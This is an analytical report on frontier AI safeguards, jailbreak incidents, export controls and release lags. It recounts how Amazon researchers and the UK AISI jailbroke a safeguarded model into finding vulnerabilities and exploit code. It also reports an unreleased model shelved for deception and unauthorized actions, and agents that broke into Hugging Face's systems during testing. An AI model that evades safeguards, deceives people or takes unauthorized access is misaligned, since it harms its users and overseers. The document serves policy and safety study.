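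One test Anthropic used to explain the decision involves adeno-associated viruses, which do not cause disease and which researchers use to carry genes into patients' cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, each with a small change. The model had to estimate how likely each variant was to still assemble properly. Its score measures how reliably it ranked shells that assembled above those that failed. The baseline was ESM-2, an AI model built specifically for proteins.

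In the launch announcement, Anthropic stressed that Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models through reasoning alone. But according to the system card, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6, including Opus 4.8, has beaten the protein model ESM-2. The basic version of the test therefore doesn't show that the unblocked model can do something the fallback model can't.

The models did differ on a harder version, in which Anthropic gave them training data from a related virus of a different type. Such data could easily mislead them. Opus 4.8 did worse with it than without it, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic takes this as a sign of better scientific judgment, which is a more worrying advantage than a slightly higher score. But predicting whether a shell assembles is the simplest problem of its kind and falls far short of designing a dangerous virus.

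On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 56%, Opus 4.8 scored 47% and human experts averaged 22%. The gap between the two models, 0.4 in log-odds, is much smaller than either model's lead over the experts, so blocking Mythos 5 on this kind of question takes little away from someone who can ask Opus 4.8 instead.

#### Two thresholds

Anthropic's safety rules set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, called CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it, though it finds this hard to determine with full confidence. Opus 4.8 gets the same level of protection, so this threshold doesn't separate the two models.

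The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic also concluded that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-funded attackers.

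The strongest evidence on the other side came from a harmless plant biology exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Independent experts estimated that plans of this quality would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

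If specialists and non-specialists had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise suggests that Mythos 5 helped close the gap in expertise, but six teams are too few to show that specialists no longer had an advantage. All six teams had the model, so the estimate of time saved depends entirely on the graders' judgment.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short mainly because it rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and because it often went along with a user's plan even after noticing flaws in it. Nobody built the designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic doesn't know whether they would work. The designs might fail there, which would make the real risk lower than it appears from the plans, but the reviewers might also have underrated a design that works.

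None of this directly measures the safeguard gap in biology, because the exercises didn't compare teams using Mythos 5 with teams using Opus 4.8. The closest comparison is from November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card's estimate that what teams produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. By that measure Mythos 5.2 was worth nearly twice as much labor, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15 days can't be compared with June's 40 to 95 because the tasks were different.

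Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees about Mythos 5.2, but asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold and doubts that these exercises would give advance warning of a sudden change. The question about the threshold is fair, because the definition of CB-2 describes what a team could accomplish, and without a stated score, outsiders can't check how close each new model comes.

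#### Narrower blocks

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the rewritten biology classifier Anthropic applied to Fable 5 in August still blocked work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks even fewer biology requests but still blocks most biology research.

Anthropic also now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is more capable, and Anthropic judged that it poses no more biological risk than Mythos 5. Biologists using the public version therefore reach the strongest model more often than in June, and get a better substitute when their requests are blocked. Security requests that Fable blocks still go to Opus 4.8.

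### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one more restriction, which worked differently from the others. Anthropic did not want the model to help other companies build frontier models faster, perhaps without comparable safeguards. Such help includes designing AI chips and setting up the systems that train a large model. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the restriction also served its commercial interests.

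These requests had no fallback. Instead, Anthropic said in the first version of the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness through safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". The system could rewrite the request or steer the model's internal activity, and the user would get a weaker answer that appeared to come from Fable 5 at full strength. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

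The plan drew heavy criticism, and Anthropic dropped it within two days. Since June 11, 2026, flagged requests about frontier AI development have fallen back to an Opus model, as requests about hacking do.

Hidden limits make it harder to measure what a model can do at full strength. Suppose an outside group gives a model 100 tasks in AI research. Without safeguards it would pass 80% of them, but the safeguards flag half the tasks and weaken the model on those, so it passes only 40% of that half and 60% overall. If the group can see which tasks were flagged, it can report the 80% score on the unflagged tasks alongside the overall 60%. The 80% is not an exact measure of the full-strength model, because the flagged tasks may also be harder. When the limits are hidden, the group sees only the 60% and has no reason to suspect that the model could do better without them.

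If a model scores 60% when it could score 80%, the error is about 1 in log-odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would make the model's capability index about one unit too low, which is nearly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used.

Although the limits affected only a small share of traffic, they could still have distorted such a test, because a benchmark about building AI models might consist almost entirely of requests that trigger them. The ability to build AI models is also the one outsiders most need to measure if they want to check whether AI is speeding up AI research. If a developer later removed a hidden limit, the next model's scores would jump even if training had not improved.

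Visible fallback can still confuse people who don't look for it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 came back on July 1 with an additional security classifier. Many users thought the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The firm could work this out because the fallback left evidence. When developers turn on automatic fallback in the API, each response records whether fallback happened, so testers can report how many tasks the weaker model answered.

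## Why can a model with safeguards still raise a security concern?

Safeguards limit who can use a dangerous ability, but the ability stays in the model's weights. A public model that refuses nearly every harmful request can still worry a government, because the harm would come in the rare cases when the safeguards fail. In June 2026 the US government acted on that worry for the first time, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks.

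As a rough formula:

added risk = chance that the barrier fails × (harm possible with the unblocked model − harm possible with other tools)

A new model can add more risk than an older one even if its safeguards are much better. As an invented example, suppose the new model could do 100 units of harm without its safeguards, and tools that anyone can get already allow 30. If the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing, the added risk is 5% × (100 − 30), or 3.5. If the older model could do 35 units of harm and its safeguards fail half the time, its added risk is 50% × (35 − 30), or 2.5.

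People can get around a model's safeguards in several ways. A user can find a jailbreak. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. A competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote in July that Chinese developers had been catching up partly by this method. An approved user of the restricted version can also misuse it or let someone else use it.

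These failures differ greatly in how much of the model's capability they expose. A narrow jailbreak may unlock one kind of answer until the developer blocks it, while stolen weights permanently expose everything the model can do. A serious estimate of the overall risk would be the sum of separate estimates for each kind of failure.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

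Within two days, Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

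At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The two sides describe the conversations that day differently. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had cited a national security threat without giving details.

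At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. It was an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that such a letter notifies one company that it needs a license for something the general rules may allow. US export rules treat access by a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

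Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had not used that power before. Other specialists doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't cover remote access.

On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick announced that the controls in the June 12 letter "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5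 came back worldwide on July 1. Some online accounts say it returned on June 18, but Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that nobody yet knew how access would be restored.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but causes more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

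Much of this extends an executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Developers may now feel more pressure to take part. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the order.

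### What each side was judging

Anthropic's best argument was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The company used weaker models to repeat the work in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anyone could therefore have done the same work with a free model and no safeguards to get around. In the formula, the second factor would be zero, so the chance of failure wouldn't matter.

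The design of the classifiers supports this argument. Anthropic deliberately blocks many security requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. This "safety margin" was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets around the classifiers may only get answers to requests within this margin, which are no more dangerous than the answers other products give, and Anthropic says this is what happened.

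Anthropic also reported that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of tasks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, argued that recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

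Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could end up using the models. When Congress asked whether Jassy's call had prompted the order, Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

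If that is the concern, it hardly matters that Amazon's researchers got only minor results. They got past some of the strongest safeguards in the industry within two days, then reported it. A foreign intelligence service could spend months trying to do the same and would keep its findings secret. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Some evidence also suggests that skilled attackers can go further than Amazon did. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5, that the UK's AISI jailbroke the model before launch. AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer work in which the model acts on its own. This fits Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks only if AISI's method was too limited to count as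 universal.

Anthropic was judging the capability that the bypass had displayed, while the officials were judging the capability that the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic's tests on weaker models resolve much of the first question but very little of the second.

These results are less conclusive than they seem, because the flaws in Amazon's report were already known or had been planted for the test. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 score within six points of each other at reproducing flaws that someone has already described. On such flaws, a bypass that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking ability could therefore look much like one that unlocked only the harmless part. Trying the same bypass on tasks where the two models' abilities differ widely, such as turning browser crashes into exploits, would help distinguish the two cases. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities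 unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

But the officials' evidence was also weaker than they may have thought, because narrow jailbreaks turn up in every model. Suppose that before June 11 they had put the chance that Fable 5's barrier would soon fail completely at 20%. If researchers find a narrow bypass in 95% of weak barriers and 80% of strong ones, finding one should raise that estimate only to about 23%. If they find one in 95% of weak barriers but just 20% of strong ones, it should rise to about 54%. These numbers are invented, but the first set is more realistic because CNAS describes such vulnerabilities as fundamental to machine learning.

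The case for the order therefore has to rest mostly on what the weights can do, which the government knew before it allowed the release. A person familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios another reason, that Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated when it should have paused or fixed the model. A slow response does raise the risk, since a jailbreak does more damage the longer it stays open, but 90 minutes seems too short to test how quickly Anthropic would respond.

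#### Outside experts

Few people outside the companies and the government had read Amazon's report. Anthropic showed it to Moussouris, who sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and once helped renegotiate international export rules on hacking tools. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concluded that the researchers had obtained only the kind of help defenders need every day, and that removing it would make the model worse at fixing software. The new classifier's extra false alarms partly support this conclusion.

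More than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They had not seen the report, so their signatures add little to Moussouris's reading of it. The signatories also argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The "not uniquely good" claim is doubtful for exploits, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at writing them.

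Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export limits on frontier models might sometimes be justified but wanted clear rules and consistent standards for them. He also questioned the administration's motives, given its open hostility to Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since early 2026 over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

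Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named CAISI when asked who in the department assesses models. CAISI could consider the safeguards excellent while the department considered the risk too high, as in the example with the 5% chance of failure. The department hasn't published an assessment that would show whether it reasoned this way.

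### The users who already had Mythos 5

The order also covered Mythos 5, but many of that model's cybersecurity safeguards were already off for its users, so the bypass can't be the reason. The concern with Mythos 5 was who had access to it.

According to Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that were to get Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5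 came out.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Nobody has published evidence that this happened or that an approved user did any harm.

The order in which the models came back suggests that who had access mattered at least as much as the jailbreak. Mythos 5 returned first, to named American organizations, while Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days. Officials were apparently more comfortable letting known organizations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than letting everyone use the heavily safeguarded Fable 5.

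### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the problem in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic defines four criteria in its post explaining the draft. The last column here is an estimate based on public accounts of the June bypass, not an official score.

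| Criterion | What it measures | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | None, if weaker public models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Limited: several flaws, but similar work each time |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Low: the researchers did part of the work by hand |
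| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Low while the report was private, higher once people described it in public |

Under the draft rules, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is graded CJS-0, the lowest grade, whatever its other three scores are. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the finding that took Fable 5 offline would get that grade. Reviewers may raise a grade if they think the rules understate the danger, for instance when a jailbreak is more dangerous combined with another, but they can't lower it.

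The zero rule makes sense for deciding which reported jailbreaks to fix first. It also makes the scale reflect Anthropic's side of the June argument, because the grade covers only the jailbreak someone has found and ignores the chance that someone will find a worse one. An official who shares Lutnick's worries could accept a grade of CJS-0 and still want the model offline.

CNAS proposed its own four criteria on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the method). Depth, which has no direct counterpart on Anthropic's scale, separates a trick that works for one answer from one that still works while the model carries out a long task by itself. This difference matters a lot for hacking because a real intrusion takes many steps.

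CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. These meetings would help with the question the officials were asking in June. If universal jailbreaks were defeating most new safeguards within weeks, even a harmless bypass would be a reason to act quickly.

Grades on Anthropic's scale also change over time. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

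### A trial with unblocked models in a biology laboratory

High test scores don't show how much harm people could do with a model that has no safeguards. The largest public experiment on this question in biology found that models helped people less than the models' scores would suggest.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless adeno-associated virus. Everyone received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the ordinary internet, and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic,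 Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The comparison comes close to measuring the second factor in the formula, because one group had the unblocked models and the other had what was available anyway. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, about ten people in the AI group should have succeeded. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate, 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's, still includes a doubling. Results on the individual tasks suggest some benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When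 Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The difficulty came partly from the models and partly from getting good answers out of them. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful source, presumably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

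So in mid-2025, safeguards in this area withheld fairly little from novices working alone. That may no longer be true, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. The trial also didn't cover well-funded teams with trained staff, who are now Anthropic's main concern in biology.

It is even weaker evidence about hacking. A novice with a perfect laboratory protocol still has to keep cells alive by hand, whereas a model can itself attack a computer network. Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated intrusions with no human help, so a user's lack of skill offers much less protection against hacking.

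### How long a restriction protects

A restriction on one company's model helps only until people can get the same ability elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can recall them or enforce safeguards on them. AISI describes their lag behind closed models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best systems can fix the flaws they find.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag differ. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were 6–7 months behind on cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Raschka found in December 2026 that the best open model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months (93 days) behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

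The two estimates of the lag differ mainly because Raschka used a general index and Epoch AI used an index of security tests. Open models do seem to lag further in security than in general ability, since Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026. Closed models had also just made an unusually large jump in hacking in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

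The two estimates also use different models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, after Epoch's October estimate. Raschka's figure also depends on the day it is calculated. When Kimi's weights came out, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on September 1, and the lag has grown by a day every day since.

Raschka counts only models that the public could use, which shortens the measured lag of open models. Project Glasswing members had Mythos Preview 63 days before anyone could use Fable 5. Measuring from the date members got access would add those 63 days to the lag of an open model that matched Mythos Preview. Counting models that only their developer has would lengthen the lag further.

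The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from nearly seven months earlier, although AISI regards that comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

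*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on September 29, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced just under six months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its security index.

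The second result concerns the model at the center of the June dispute. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5, so even a permanent ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have kept roughly that level of hacking ability out of general circulation for only about five months. Moussouris had predicted in June that foreign and open models would catch up "within months".

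Five months can help if defenders use them to find and fix flaws, but a fix protects people only once they install it. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

As open models catch up, a jailbreak of the older closed model becomes less valuable. In the example with invented numbers, if freely available tools come to allow 95 units of harm instead of 30, the added risk from the 100-unit model falls from 3.5 to 0.25. But developers keep releasing stronger models, and each one opens a new gap. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

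## How far ahead are models that have not been released?

In the best-documented case from 2026, Anthropic's staff had a new model 105 days before the public got one about as capable. OpenAI took about seven months to release GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, so the wait seems to have shortened. But in November 2026, employees of both companies described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones. They gave no figures, and some of those models may never be released.

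### When the lag starts and ends

A release lag starts when a developer first has a capability, but developers seldom publish that date. Outsiders have to measure from whatever date they can find, which may be the end of training, first internal use, first use by partners, or just the first public mention.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is at least comparable to Claude Mythos Preview in most areas. Anthropic had made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use 105 days earlier, on February 24, according to the model's system card. It announced partner access on April 7, 63 days before releasing Fable 5. The lag would be longer if counted from Mythos Preview's training, during which Anthropic saw signs of unusually strong abilities.

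The February date may be slightly too early for the model that partners received, because Anthropic improved Mythos Preview between the UK AI Security Institute's two rounds of testing.

When the release lag ends depends on the task. Fable 5 gave the public a model of this class for ordinary programming in June, but Anthropic still blocks exploit writing in the public version, so Anthropic's lag for that skill hasn't ended. The public got roughly the same hacking ability from the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, which was 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

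### Dated cases

Each lag in the table starts from the earliest date that seems reasonably well supported. If that date comes from a public mention of a model that already existed, the lag shown is a minimum.

| Model | Earliest known date | What happened then | Comparable public model | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | OpenAI finished training | March 2023 | About 7 months |
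| o1 | November 2023 | The project "Q-star" already existed | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | OpenAI announced its result | No clear date | Several months planned |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Internal use began | Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 10, 2026 | OpenAI had announced a delay | September 3, 2026 | At least 24 days |
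| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 14, 2026 | Anthropic described it in a report | Perhaps Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | At least 18 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026 | OpenAI canceled its release | Probably GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | At least 34 days |

The GPT-4 date comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI kept testing and improving the model after August 2022, so the version customers got differed somewhat from the one that finished training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study by Apollo Research, counts six months of internal availability instead of seven.

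The ten-month figure for o1, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog. It probably overstates the lag for o1's full abilities, because Q-star was an early stage of the work on o1.

The olympiad model was an experimental system that scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said in a post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that GPT-5 was coming soon but that the company had no plans to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. So when GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI already had an unreleased model that was better at mathematics. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, promised a later and better version, according to The Decoder's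 *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. That makes it hard to say when the lag ended, because a better version may come out well after OpenAI could have released the original.

Anthropic described Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell.

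Model 2 may not have stayed ahead of released models for long. On September 1, Anthropic called the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its "latest and most capable". If that comparison included internal models, the public had access to a model at least as capable as Model 2 within 18 days of hearing about Model 2, except in the areas that Fable's safeguards block. If the comparison covered only released models, Model 2 could still have been ahead.

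Among the 2026 cases, only the Mythos Preview row measures the lag from a known date inside the company. The other three lags look short because they start from a public mention, so we can't conclude from them that the typical lag has fallen to a few weeks.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

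Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Being able to work alone for longer makes a model more useful, but also gives it more chances to do something nobody authorized.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If it was at least as capable as GPT-6.1, the failed safety tests delayed the release of that level of capability by at most two months compared with OpenAI's October plan. OpenAI's staff may have kept using GPT-6.1 after the cancellation. Jain said that the company wanted its models to be safe both internally and in products.

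### What makes the lag longer

Developers most often cite safety testing when they hold back a model, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-6 Astra in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always planned to act if capabilities were getting ahead of safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Accidents inside the companies had also made researchers more cautious. During internal testing, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios that this incident started a broader change in how AI companies thought about building stronger models (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

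Some developers now review a model's safety before their own staff can use it. Anthropic's first such review, for Mythos Preview, took 24 hours. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that can block internal use. These reviews make it harder to measure how far ahead unreleased models are, because an extra month of testing before staff get a model adds a month to the time from training to release but doesn't change the lag from first internal use to release.

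Computing power matters too, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. The olympiad model relied partly on extra computing power for each answer, which is much easier to provide for six competition problems than for millions of users. Anthropic also cut the price by more than half between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which suggests that the earlier model was expensive to run. But Anthropic gave safeguards, not cost, as its reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview, and Tworek said the olympiad model was delayed because public releases need more polish. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of either delay was due to computing power.

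Government review can delay a release by weeks. The voluntary system that the White House set up in June lets developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release, which is more than a quarter of Mythos Preview's 105 days. The review may add less time if it runs alongside the company's own tests. Mythos Preview's 105 days become 127 if counted to July 1, when Fable 5 returned from its suspension.

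Finally, a company may keep a model private because the model is useful for research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, asked why a developer would sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own work. Their example was Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and kept for its engineers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that if AI could do the work of a company's researchers, using it internally might become worth more than selling access to it. A company that expected the first developer of human-level AI to win the whole market would have another reason to keep rivals away from its best model.

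### What makes it shorter

Competition is the main pressure to release models sooner. Buck and Anders argue that OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it had a large lead, and that it probably couldn't do the same with a leading model now. A company that waits may lose customers to a rival that releases an equally good model first, and the delay then won't have kept the capability from anyone.

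Investors add to the pressure. In September, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic's new versions that week addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals.

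Safeguards can also shorten the lag for most users. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been unable to block the riskiest abilities of Astra and Fable, they would have had to hold back each model until they were comfortable releasing all of its abilities.

Developers also learn from users. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, models that go to outside customers are currently more likely to go through several rounds of testing and get feedback from different kinds of users. Buck and Anders note that even the people who built ChatGPT seem to have been surprised by its success. A company that uses its best model only internally may therefore understand it less well, which is a disadvantage even if the company doesn't need the revenue.

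The August delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI slowed Astra while Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models did not need a pause. But Astra came out on September 3, only about a month after OpenAI announced the delay.

### The strongest claim of a wide gap

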